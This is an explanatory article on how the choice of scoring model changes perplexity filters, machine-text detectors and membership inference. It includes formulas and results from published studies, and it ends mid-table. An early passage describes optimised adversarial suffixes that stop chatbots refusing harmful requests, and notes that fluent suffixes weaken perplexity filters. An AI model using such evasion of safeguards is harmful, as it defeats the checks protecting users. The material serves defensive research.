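# How the Choice of Scoring Model Affects Perplexity Filters, Machine-Text Detectors and Membership Inference

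## What does a scoring model do in a monitoring system?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. A chatbot uses these probabilities to write, repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text. The same probabilities can also show how likely an existing text is, whoever wrote it, and several kinds of monitoring tool rely on this. Perplexity filters look for abnormal prompts before a chatbot answers them. Machine-text detectors look for essays, reviews or news articles that an AI system wrote. Membership inference tests look for texts that were in a model's training data. Each tool runs the text through a language model, reduces the probabilities to a single number and compares that number with a threshold.

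The *scoring model* is the model that supplies the probabilities. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (Sun and Cai, 2026) uses the term for both tasks. People often choose a scoring model for convenience, but the resulting score depends on that choice. The practical questions are how much the score varies between scoring models and whether a result obtained with one holds with another.

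### From tokens to perplexity

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. At each position, the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and are called the next-token distribution. To generate text, software draws a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. To score a finished text, software feeds it to the model and looks up the probability of the actual next token at each position. A single run of the model yields these probabilities for all positions at once (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*).

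Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text, which for anything longer than a sentence is vanishingly small. Tools therefore add logarithms instead. The sum is the text's log-likelihood. Reversing the sign and dividing by the number of tokens N gives the log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given tokens 1 to i−1)

Perplexity is the exponential of this average. With base-2 logarithms, the average is measured in bits, and each extra bit means half the probability. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a draw from four equally likely tokens. Machine-learning papers often call this average the "loss", because training a language model means reducing it on the training texts.

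Suppose two models, A and B, score the same four-token text.

| Token | Probability under A | Bits | Probability under B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.75 | | 2 |
| Perplexity | | about 3.4 | | 4 |

With a threshold of 3.7, a prompt filter that blocks everything above the threshold lets this text through if A does the scoring and blocks it if B does. A machine-text detector that flags everything below the threshold flags the text as machine-written under A but not under B. Neither model has malfunctioned, but they score the text differently, and the threshold suits at most one of them.

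The average also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Biderman and colleagues offer bits per byte (total bits divided by the text's length in bytes) as a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes that claim.

### When a high score is suspicious and when a low one is

Prompt filters treat high perplexity as a warning sign. They defend against attacks in which an optimiser searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, stops a chatbot from refusing it. These strings usually look like gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of harmful requests without such strings, and blocked anything above it. On five chat models, at most 1% of the attacked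 prompts got through.

They also tried a windowed version, which cuts the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk exceeds a threshold. This can help when a suffix is too short to raise the whole prompt's average much. If 480 ordinary tokens average 3 bits each and a 20-token suffix averages 15 bits per token, the whole prompt averages only about 3.5 bits per token, but a window entirely inside the suffix averages about 15.

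The plain filter also wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one about 9%. Jain and colleagues judged losing one benign query in ten untenable if the system simply discards what it flags. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as legitimate content that naturally scores high. Newer attacks use optimised suffixes that read as fluent text, which weakens both filters. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) study these attacks in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*.

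Machine-text detectors treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text. This reasoning goes back to *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), which argues that most systems produce natural-looking text by drawing from the most likely next tokens, while people also use less likely ones. A text made up almost entirely of likely tokens is therefore suspect, even if it is just dull human writing. A bland paragraph that passes a prompt filter may look machine-written to a detector using the same scoring model.

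Membership inference also looks for low values, but specifically under the model whose training data is in question. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so examples with low loss are more likely to be members of the training set (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*). The loss has to be unusually low for that particular text, though. A standard software licence might have a loss of half a bit per token under any competent model, whether or not that copy was in the training data. A loss of 2 bits per token on a private letter is higher, but it is better evidence of membership if a comparable model has a loss of 3.5 on the same letter.

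### The parts a model can play

In the private letter example, the *target model* is the one whose training data is under examination, and the *reference model* is a comparable model that shows how predictable the letter is in general. In machine-text detection, the model that wrote the text is the *generator*. Scoring is *matched* if the scoring model is the generator and *mismatched* if it is a different model. Sun and Cai likewise note that the scoring model in membership inference is typically the target model, whereas in detection it need not be the generator. Jain and colleagues let each chat model score its own incoming prompts, but a separate model could also do this.

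In practice the scorer is often some other model, partly because companies keep the weights of their leading models private. Outsiders then depend on the company's API, the interface that lets other programs use the model. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that most public APIs at the time could score a text the user supplied, though ChatGPT's could not. Access has since narrowed. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), which covers closed models released up to March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models have never given out log-probabilities, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens per position, down from twenty with GPT-4o. Even an API that returns log-probabilities may not be enough for a monitor, which needs scores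 for text that someone else wrote. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that some closed APIs return log-probabilities only for text they generate.

A teacher who doesn't know which chatbot, if any, wrote an essay can't choose that chatbot's model to score it, even if the model's weights are open. The usual solution is to score every text with one open model. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) uses a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a common measure of its size) to score text from six much newer generators, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

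Compute and fees also affect the choice of scoring model. A filter in front of a busy chatbot has to score every prompt, and some detectors score each text many times. DetectGPT, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, computes a *curvature score*, which is the log-probability of a passage minus the average log-probability of slightly reworded copies of it. Machine text tends to sit near a local peak in probability, so rewording lowers its probability, while rewording human text may raise or lower it. Detection improved as the number of copies rose to about 100 per passage, and the scoring model has to process each copy. To save on fees, Mitchell and colleagues tested generators behind paid APIs on 150 examples instead of 500.

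Using a substitute scoring model harms machine-text detection less than membership inference, because another model can still measure whether a text consists of likely tokens. The simple membership test cannot run without the target model's own loss, which a substitute cannot measure.

### How to tell whether a score works

Every threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. The *true-positive rate* is the share of positives (machine texts, say) that a threshold catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the first rate against the second for all thresholds. The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for random scores, 1 for perfect ones, and below 0.5 when negatives tend to score higher than positives.

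A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can be useless to anyone who must avoid false accusations. Suppose it scores 100 human texts and 100 machine texts. Ten of the human texts are boilerplate and score as more machine-like than any machine text. Every machine text outscores the other 90 of the 100 human texts, so the AUROC is 0.90. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector can flag only one human text, so its threshold must lie above at least nine of the ten boilerplate texts. That puts the threshold above every machine text too, and the detector catches none of them.

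A different detector might score 30 of 100 machine texts above all the human texts and rank the other 70 randomly among them. Its AUROC is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, but it catches at least 30 of the 100 machine texts at the same 1% false positive rate.

Carlini and colleagues found this problem when they tested membership inference on an image classifier. The plain loss test guessed membership correctly 60% of the time on a balanced set, where chance is 50%, but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. Its advantage over chance came entirely from high-loss images, and the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating attacks by their true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *ImpMIA*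 (2025) later reported two attacks, also with images, that both reach an area under the ROC curve of about 0.81, though one of them fails at low false-positive rates.

Researchers in text detection have adopted this measure, usually at a 1% false-positive rate. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports it alongside AUROC, and Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, make it their main result because false accusations are harmful in schools, science and offices. Even 1% is high for some of these settings. At that rate, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse 100 of their writers.

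AUROC also does not depend on where the threshold is set. If a new scoring model adds half a bit to every text's score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold set for the old model will flag the wrong texts. A published AUROC therefore cannot show that a deployed threshold will still work with a new scoring model.

### The simplest scores

Four scores can be computed from one scoring model's next-token distributions alone. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.25, and "sofa" and "roof" 0.125 each, and that the next word in the text is "floor".

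- *Likelihood* uses the probability of the actual token, here 0.25, or 2 bits. Averaged over the text, this is the log-perplexity with its sign reversed.
- *Rank* uses the token's place in the list, here second.
- *Log-rank* takes the logarithm of the rank before averaging, so that one odd surname in 20,000th place does not swamp the rest of the text.
- *Entropy* ignores which token came next and measures how spread out the distribution was: the average number of bits over all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 1.75 bits, and it would be the same had the cat sat on the roof.

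Gehrmann and colleagues built the probability, rank and entropy tests into a visual tool. It colours a word green if the word ranks in the scoring model's top 10 predictions, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. The tool raised students' accuracy at telling generated from real texts from 54% to 72%. In an automatic test with GPT-2 as the scorer, the distribution of ranks reached an AUROC of 0.87, and the average probability reached 0.71 ± 0.25. That test used only 50 articles from each of six sources.

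Larger comparisons came later. Mitchell and colleagues used matched scoring on five generators with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, all *base models*, which have only been pretrained. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, used mismatched scoring. A 2-billion-parameter model scored text from five generators with 7 to 119 billion parameters, all *instruct models*, which have been trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the average AUROC over the generators.

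| Score | Mitchell and colleagues, news | Mitchell and colleagues, stories | Wang and colleagues, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Rank | 0.76 | 0.83 | not tested |
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

Log-rank performs best in the older results, where entropy is close to worthless, but entropy performs best in the newer ones. The two studies also disagree about whether human or machine text has higher entropy. Mitchell and colleagues found that machine text more often did and scored it accordingly, which gave an AUROC of 0.38 on stories, worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues assume that human text generally has higher entropy, as Gehrmann and colleagues had also found. Gehrmann and colleagues noted that a 2008 study had found the opposite, and attributed the reversal to better language models. On the texts of Wang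 and colleagues, the 2023 rule of Mitchell and colleagues would have an AUROC of about 0.19 and would mostly flag human writers.

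## Why does the same text score differently under different models?

A text's log-perplexity depends on how unpredictable the writing is and on how well the scoring model predicts that kind of writing. Changing the scoring model changes only the second part. For averages over many texts, a short formula separates the two parts and shows when a low score suggests that a machine wrote the text and when it suggests that a person did.

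### The gap between human and machine text

In a given context, h is how often a large population of human writers would use each token next, m is the probability that the generator picks it, and q is the probability that the scoring model assigns to it. Treating human writing as random draws from h is a simplification, since people don't pick tokens at random.

If q matched h exactly, the average log-perplexity of human text would equal the entropy of h, where the sum runs over all tokens t:

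H(h) = Σ h(t) × log [1/h(t)]

No scoring model can average fewer bits than this on human text. A model whose probabilities differ from h needs extra bits, and the average number of extra bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(h‖q) = Σ h(t) × log [h(t)/q(t)]

The divergence is zero if q equals h and positive otherwise. Its order matters, since KL(h‖q) and KL(q‖h) usually differ. Entropy plus divergence gives the average log-perplexity of human text under q, and the same holds for machine text with m in place of h. Subtracting the machine average from the human average gives the gap between them:

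gap = [H(h) − H(m)] + [KL(h‖q) − KL(m‖q)]

A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing works only if this gap is positive. The choice of scoring model q can widen, close or reverse the gap, because it changes the divergences but not the entropies, which are properties of the two kinds of writing.

A language with only two tokens, A and B, is enough to show all three. Suppose people use them equally often, so h = (0.5, 0.5), while the generator outputs A 90% of the time, so m = (0.9, 0.1). Human text then has an entropy of 1 bit per token and machine text 0.47 bits, a difference of 0.53. The table adds the divergences for four scoring models.

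| Scoring model q | Human text, bits | Machine text, bits | KL(h‖q) − KL(m‖q) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.74 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 1.27 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1.13 | 0.64 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.53 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 1.13 | 1.61 | −1.02 | −0.49 |

The model (0.9, 0.1) is the generator, so scoring with it is matched scoring. The model (0.3, 0.7) gives B the higher probability. Under it, machine text has higher perplexity than human text, so a detector that flags low perplexity would mostly flag human text.

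The model (0.5, 0.5) has no gap because it is uniform, so every token scores one bit, whoever wrote it. It also happens to equal h, but a perfect model of human text does not in general have a zero gap. For example, if people used A 60% of the time and the scoring model matched them exactly, the gap to the same generator would be about 0.18 bits.

A larger gap doesn't always mean better detection. In this language, the log-perplexity of a ten-token text depends only on how many As it contains, so every scoring model that gives A the higher probability ranks these texts in the same order. These models therefore have the same AUROC, whether the gap is 1.27 bits or 0.49, but they need different thresholds. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, models can also rank the texts differently.

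Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, use the divergence bracket to ask which scoring model is best. They argue informally that if no candidate model is closer to human writing than the generator is, the generator is the worst choice, because it has the smallest gap. In the two-token language, for example, a scoring model of (0.99, 0.01) exaggerates the generator's preference for A and has a gap of 2.65 bits, more than twice the generator's.

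The condition is plausible when the generator is a strong model and the candidates are weak ones, since training pushes a model towards human text. It fails for (0.7, 0.3), which is closer to human text than the generator and has a smaller gap. Kashtan and Kipnis tested four open scoring models on texts written by OpenAI's GPT-3 Curie and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-2 and Phi-2 separated single human and machine sentences best on every dataset, ahead of Falcon and Llama. Kashtan and Kipnis leave open how to choose or build the best scoring model.

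The formula describes averages, and single texts approach those averages only as they get longer. Kashtan and Kipnis found perplexity useless for sentences of about ten tokens or fewer. When a model scores its own output, the divergence is zero, so the log-perplexity of a long text should settle near the entropy of the model's predictions. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) checked this with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the log-perplexity of each model's own texts stayed within two standard deviations of that entropy throughout. When Llama scored a long text by OpenAI's o1 Pro, the log-perplexity was several standard deviations above the entropy. An excess is expected when one model scores another's text, although the paper's theory covers only models scoring their own.

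### The ideal test compares two probabilities

Log-perplexity has a weakness that no choice of q removes. Take two sentences of equal length. One is a stock phrase with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰ both under the generator and among human writers. The other is unusual, with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰ under the generator and 1 in 2²⁶ among human writers. A perplexity detector flags the stock phrase, although the generator and a person are equally likely to write it. It misses the unusual sentence, which the generator is 64 times as likely as a person to write.

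The better score is the likelihood ratio m(x)/h(x), the probability of the whole text x under the generator divided by its probability among human writers. If both distributions are known exactly, flagging the texts with the highest ratios catches at least as many machine texts as any other rule with the same false-positive rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma, 1933).

In *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) calculated how quickly this ideal test improves with length. At a fixed false-positive rate, the share of machine texts that the test misses shrinks roughly as 2^(−n × KL(h‖m)), where n is the number of tokens. In the two-token language, KL(h‖m) is 0.74 bits, so once texts are long enough, ten more tokens cut the misses by a factor of about 165. This calculation treats tokens as independent. Varshney and colleagues argue that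 detection is harder in real text, where tokens depend on each other, so the result is a limit on what a detector can achieve.

KL(h‖m) is also the number of extra bits the generator needs to predict human text. Better language models need fewer, so their output is harder to detect even with the ideal test.

Nobody can compute the ideal ratio for real text, because companies often withhold the generator's probabilities and nobody knows the human distribution. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) assumes only that the human distribution lies in a known set, and requires false alarms to become vanishingly rare for every distribution in that set. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) estimates both distributions from human and machine-written reference texts. It fits simple models that predict each symbol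 from the previous one alone, and proves that its score equals a normalised log-likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses under such models. Both approaches depend on how well the assumed set or the reference texts represent the people whose writing the detector will judge.

### One ratio for detection and membership inference

Membership inference also tests whether a text is more probable under one model than expected. Naseh and Mireshghallah argued in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) that membership tests and machine-text detectors rely on much the same likelihood signals. Koike, Dugan and colleagues proved in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) that, under strong assumptions, the same likelihood ratio is the best possible test for both tasks.

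For detection, the proof is short because the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the ratio directly. For membership inference, the two hypotheses concern how the target model's N training texts were chosen. Either the developer drew all of them at random from human writing, or x was included deliberately and only the other N − 1 were drawn at random. Koike and colleagues assume that the model has unlimited capacity and fits its training set perfectly. Its probability for x then equals the fraction of the training set made up of copies of x, so anyone who can obtain that probability can calculate the number of copies, k.

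If the developer drew all N texts at random, the number of copies of x, k, follows a binomial distribution with mean N × h(x). If someone planted x, k is one plus a binomial count from the other N − 1 draws. The probability of seeing k copies in the planted case, divided by the probability in the random case, is k/(N × h(x)). Since k/N is the model's probability for x, this is the likelihood ratio again, with the target model in place of the generator.

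If a standard rejection letter accounts for one in every 100,000 human texts, a training set of a million texts should contain about ten copies by chance. If the model's probability for the letter also implies ten copies, the ratio of implied to expected copies is 1, and there is no evidence that anyone added the letter deliberately. A particular private letter might have a probability of one in a billion, so we would expect 0.001 copies. If the model's probability implies one copy, the ratio is 1,000.

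This result depends largely on its assumptions. A model that fits its training set perfectly, with nothing to make it generalise, is a lookup table. It assigns zero probability to any text outside the training set and can generate only exact copies of what is in it. Machine-written text and training text are then the same, so it is less surprising that one test suits both tasks. With a lookup table, we could also determine membership without any knowledge of human writing, because every text with a probability above zero must be in the training set. The ratio is used for a slightly different question, whether someone added the text deliberately or it got there by chance.

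Real models generalise, and their developers typically train them on most of the data only once. Koike and colleagues acknowledge this and say that other measures of membership may work better than the model's probability in practice. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why researchers in the two fields keep inventing similar scores.

Koike and colleagues also show that, on a balanced set of texts, the ideal test's accuracy can exceed that of guessing by at most the square root of KL(h‖m)/8, with natural logarithms. For a single token of the two-token language, this allows an accuracy of up to 75%, and the true maximum is 70%. They state the bound for both detection and membership inference, but they derive it from the distance between model text and human text, which is the right distance for detection. In membership inference, both members and non-members may be human text, and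 the relevant distance is between models trained with and without x.

### Existing methods as approximations

The human probability h(x) is the missing piece in both tasks, and Koike and colleagues sort existing methods by what they use instead.

| Stand-in for the human probability | Membership methods | Machine-text detectors |
|---|---|---|
| A second language model | Reference | Binoculars |
| A file-compression program | Zlib | |
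| Token frequencies in a large collection of text | DC-PDD | |
| The scoring model's probabilities for altered copies | Neighborhood attack | DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT |

The Reference method comes closest to the ideal ratio because it subtracts the text's loss under a reference model from its loss under the target model. The Zlib method divides the loss by the text's compressed size, on the theory that repetitive text is easy for any model to predict. Fast-DetectGPT is a version of Mitchell and colleagues' curvature score that takes less computation. It replaces the reworded copies of the text with a calculation over the other tokens that could have come next. Binoculars divides the text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which is the average cross-entropy between two models' predictions along the text.

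Some of these methods fit the scheme only loosely. Binoculars divides one logarithm by another, whereas the logarithm of the ideal ratio is one logarithm minus another. The methods in the last row use the scoring model for both halves of the comparison, so they stand in for human writing only if rewording a text changes its human probability less than its probability under the model. Koike and colleagues also place several methods outside the scheme, including Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text (the lowest 20% in their tests). They also call DC-PDD an exception, although they list it among the approximations.

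### Do good methods work on both tasks?

If this account is right, a method that approximates the ratio well should do well on both tasks. Koike and colleagues tested seven membership methods, five detectors and the four simple scores (likelihood, rank, log-rank and entropy) on 13 domains and ten models. In their setup, DetectGPT and the Neighborhood attack use the same formula and give identical results, so only 15 of the 16 methods are distinct.

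The membership inference experiments used five domains of the Pile, a public collection of training text: Wikipedia, general web pages, PubMed Central, arXiv and the forum Hacker News. The targets were five Pythia models trained on the Pile. Members came from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, after a filter had removed overlapping passages. The detection experiments used eight domains, from news and scientific abstracts to recipes and poetry, with text generated by GPT-2 XL, MPT-30B-Chat, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

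The experiment used the target model or the generator to score text where that model's probabilities were available, and two small open models for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table also shows the second model that Reference and Binoculars need.

| Task | Scoring model | Second model for Reference | Second model for Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The target: Pythia, 160 million to 12 billion parameters | Pythia-70M | Pythia trained on deduplicated data |
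| Matched detection | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 Small | A chat version of GPT-2 XL |
| Matched detection | MPT-30B-Chat | MPT-7B-Chat | MPT-30B |
| Matched detection | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | LLaMA-7B-Chat | LLaMA-2-70B |
| Mismatched detection | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M trained on deduplicated data |
| Mismatched detection | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |

Koike and colleagues ranked the methods by average AUROC on each task and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66 overall and 0.78 among the ten best membership inference methods. Binoculars, which was built to detect machine text, had the highest average AUROC on both tasks. These rankings cover the five Pythia targets and the three open generators, so all the scoring is matched.

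The agreement is about the order of the methods, not how well they work. The best methods were close to perfect at matched detection, where Binoculars had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on abstracts, books, news and poetry. Membership inference was close to guessing. Averaged over the five domains, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.515 on the smallest Pythia and 0.551 on the largest, while Min-K%++, a standardised version of Min-K%, had 0.510 and 0.574. Much of the membership ranking therefore depends on differences of a few hundredths. Koike and colleagues compared methods by AUROC alone, so Binoculars ranking first doesn't show that it can identify members at a low false-positive rate.

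Zlib is one of two methods that did much worse on detection than their formulas suggest. It came 10th of 15 on membership inference and 14th on detection. Machine text has both a lower loss and a smaller compressed size than human text, so dividing one by the other removes most of the signal. Compressed size is an acceptable substitute for the probability that a human would write a text only when all the texts are human-written.

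Reference had the lowest average AUROC on matched detection, about 0.63. On LLaMA's recipes it reached only 0.126, far worse than guessing. The likely cause is its second model, LLaMA-7B-Chat. This model is a smaller relative of the generator with similar tuning, so it probably also gives high probabilities to the machine text. Reference has the same form as the ideal ratio, but it can still fail when its denominator doesn't resemble human writing.

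### Transfer between tasks is not transfer between scoring models

These results show that a good method for one task is often good for the other, but not that a result obtained with one scoring model holds for another. The theorem's numerator uses the generator's or the target's own probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where a third model supplies them. The main experiment doesn't cover those cases either, because the model under examination scored every text.

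The tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4 are relevant because both small models scored the same texts. The table shows the AUROC for four methods on text written by GPT-4.

| Method | News, Llama | News, Pythia | Abstracts, Llama | Abstracts, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.661 | 0.840 | 0.385 | 0.519 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.380 | 0.863 | 0.719 | 0.687 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.465 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.587 |
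| Binoculars | 0.830 | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.945 |

On news, Binoculars is the best of the four detectors with Llama as the scoring model and the worst with Pythia. Fast-DetectGPT is the best with Pythia but does worse than random guessing with Llama. The reversal in the two-token language also occurs in real text. When Llama is used to score abstracts by likelihood, GPT-4's tend to be more surprising than human ones.

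The pattern extends beyond these four methods. In the published scores, averaged over abstracts, books, news and poetry by both generators, Min-K%++ ranks first of 15 methods with Pythia and 12th with Llama. The rank correlation between the two scoring models is only about 0.2, compared with 0.66 between the two tasks. This comparison covers only two models, and they differ in size, age and training data, so it can't show which difference matters. But it suggests that changing the scoring model can alter a ranking of methods more than changing the task does.

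In their main summary of these tests, Koike and colleagues average the results from the two scoring models, which hides how much those results differ. For GPT-4's news articles, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both average 0.67, but Binoculars is far better with one model and Fast-DetectGPT with the other.

Sun and Cai found a similar reversal with larger and newer scoring models. Five open models scored the same 1,200 texts, half of them written by people and half by GPT-4o. The AUROC of plain likelihood ranged from 0.644 with OLMo-7B to 0.824 with Qwen3-14B. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.773 with OLMo and 0.706 with Qwen, so a researcher who tested the detectors with only one of these two models would recommend a detector that does worse with the other.

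The differences between models nearly vanished when Sun and Cai stopped reducing each text to one fixed average. Their method computes each token's probability several times, with different amounts of preceding text, and fits a regression to the results. Its AUROC was between 0.985 and 0.996 with all five models. OLMo's probabilities evidently contained enough information to separate the texts, but plain likelihood discarded much of it. But the regression needs labelled examples of human and machine writing, and Sun and Cai fitted it separately for each scoring model.

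## Does comparing two scoring models remove the dependence on either?

Log-perplexity depends on how predictable a text's subject is and how predictable the writer's choices are, but only the writer's choices are evidence of who wrote the text. Several detectors therefore subtract or divide by a baseline, often using a second model. If the baseline also corrected for the quirks of the scoring model, a monitor's choice of models would matter much less.

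### The hidden prompt

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, illustrate the problem using a prompt that asks GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply describes "Dr. Capy Cosmos" and his work on black holes. These words are likely given the prompt, but a detector receives only the reply, and without the prompt they are very unlikely. The open model Falcon gives the reply a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector that flags text with low perplexity classifies it as human writing.

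A prompt can also lower perplexity rather than raise it. For example, "1, 2, 3," might produce "4, 5, 6", which has a very low perplexity whether a person or a model writes it. No single log-perplexity threshold can work for both kinds of text.

### DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT takes its baseline from reworded copies of the text. T5, a model that fills gaps in text, makes each copy by replacing about 15% of the tokens, and the scoring model p scores the original and the copies:

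curvature score = log p(text) − average of log p(copy)

The copies are still about a capybara astrophysicist, so the odd subject lowers both terms. But in the test by Hans and colleagues, with Llama 2 13B as the scoring model, the capybara reply scored 0.14, just under the threshold of 0.17, so DetectGPT wrongly classed it as human.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the reworded copies with alternatives to one token at a time. A sampling model q reads the text up to a given position and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The scoring model p supplies the log-probability of the actual token and of each alternative. The baseline μ is the average log-probability of the alternatives, weighted by q and summed over the positions in the text:

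μ = Σ over positions Σ over tokens t of q(t) × log p(t)

Fast-DetectGPT score = [log p(text) − μ] / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the alternatives' total log-probability. Human texts score around 0 and machine texts around 3. One run of each model covers every position, so Fast-DetectGPT took about four minutes on a test that took DetectGPT about 22 hours.

The cross-perplexity of q and p is −μ divided by the number of tokens, so the numerator of the score, per token, is the cross-perplexity minus the log-perplexity. If q and p are the same model, the cross-perplexity is that model's entropy, and the numerator is likelihood plus entropy. Bao and colleagues tested this with matched scoring on five open generators. The average AUROC was 0.868 for likelihood alone, 0.505 for entropy alone and 0.989 for the combined score.

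Entropy alone detects very little there, but it is a useful baseline because it measures how uncertain the scoring model is about each token before seeing it. For news articles by ChatGPT, the standard deviation of the log-likelihood across tokens was 2.19, and adding the entropy at each token to its log-likelihood reduced this to 1.63.

### Binoculars

Binoculars uses the same two quantities but divides them:

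Binoculars score = log-perplexity under p / cross-perplexity of q and p

By default, p is Falcon-7B-Instruct and q is the base model Falcon-7B. The instruct model scores both the actual tokens and the alternatives, while the base model only supplies the weights for the alternatives. The original paper's introduction assigns the numerator to the "observer" model, but an appendix calls Falcon-7B-Instruct, the model used in the numerator, the "performer". Wang and colleagues, who follow the official code, use the same model in the numerator and inside the logarithm of the denominator. *CrisisFake* (2026) also takes the perplexity from the performer. The two models must share a tokenizer because the formula compares their probabilities token by token.

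*MOSAIC* (2024) explains the ratio in terms of data compression. The numerator is the average code length of the actual text under p, and the denominator is the expected code length if q had picked the tokens. A ratio well below 1 means the writer's choices were more predictable than q's would have been in the same places. Hans and colleagues classify any text with a ratio below 0.901 as machine text.

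The US Constitution has a reported log-perplexity of 0.668 and a cross-perplexity of 0.879. Its score is 0.668 / 0.879 = 0.76, so Binoculars classifies a document from 1787 as machine-written. The capybara reply has more than three times the Constitution's log-perplexity but almost the same score, 0.73. This implies that its cross-perplexity is about 3.0.

The ratio also gives two Bob Dylan songs similar scores. "Blowin' in the Wind" has a log-perplexity of 1.12 and the unreleased "To Fall in Love with You" has one of 3.30, but their ratios are 0.92 and 1.01, and Binoculars correctly classifies both as human.

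### The implicit reward score

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, dispense with the alternatives and compare two models on the actual text:

implicit reward = log p_instruct(text) − log p_base(text)

A high value points to machine writing. The name comes from a common way to train instruct models, which increases a reward based on human preferences but penalises the model for moving too far from its base version. Ideally, the trained model gives each text a probability proportional to p_base(text) × exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward as β times the difference above, plus a constant. Real instruct models may not match this ideal, so the score only approximates a reward.

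It also has the form of the ideal likelihood ratio, with the instruct model standing in for the generator and the base model for human writers. In tests by Koike and colleagues, the similar Reference method failed on recipes when its second model was a chat model.

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it grows or shrinks with the length of the text. Liu and colleagues found that the best threshold changed roughly linearly with length. A threshold chosen on short texts can therefore fail on long ones even if the two models stay the same.

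One word is enough to compare the formulas. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" an instruct model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.25, and "sofa" and "roof" 0.125 each. Its base model gives "floor" 0.5, "mat" 0.25 and the other two 0.125 each. The cross-perplexity is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2 bits. The table shows the result of each method for three possible next words.

| Score | Model that scores the actual word | Source of the baseline | "mat" | "floor" | "roof" |
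|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | Instruct | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
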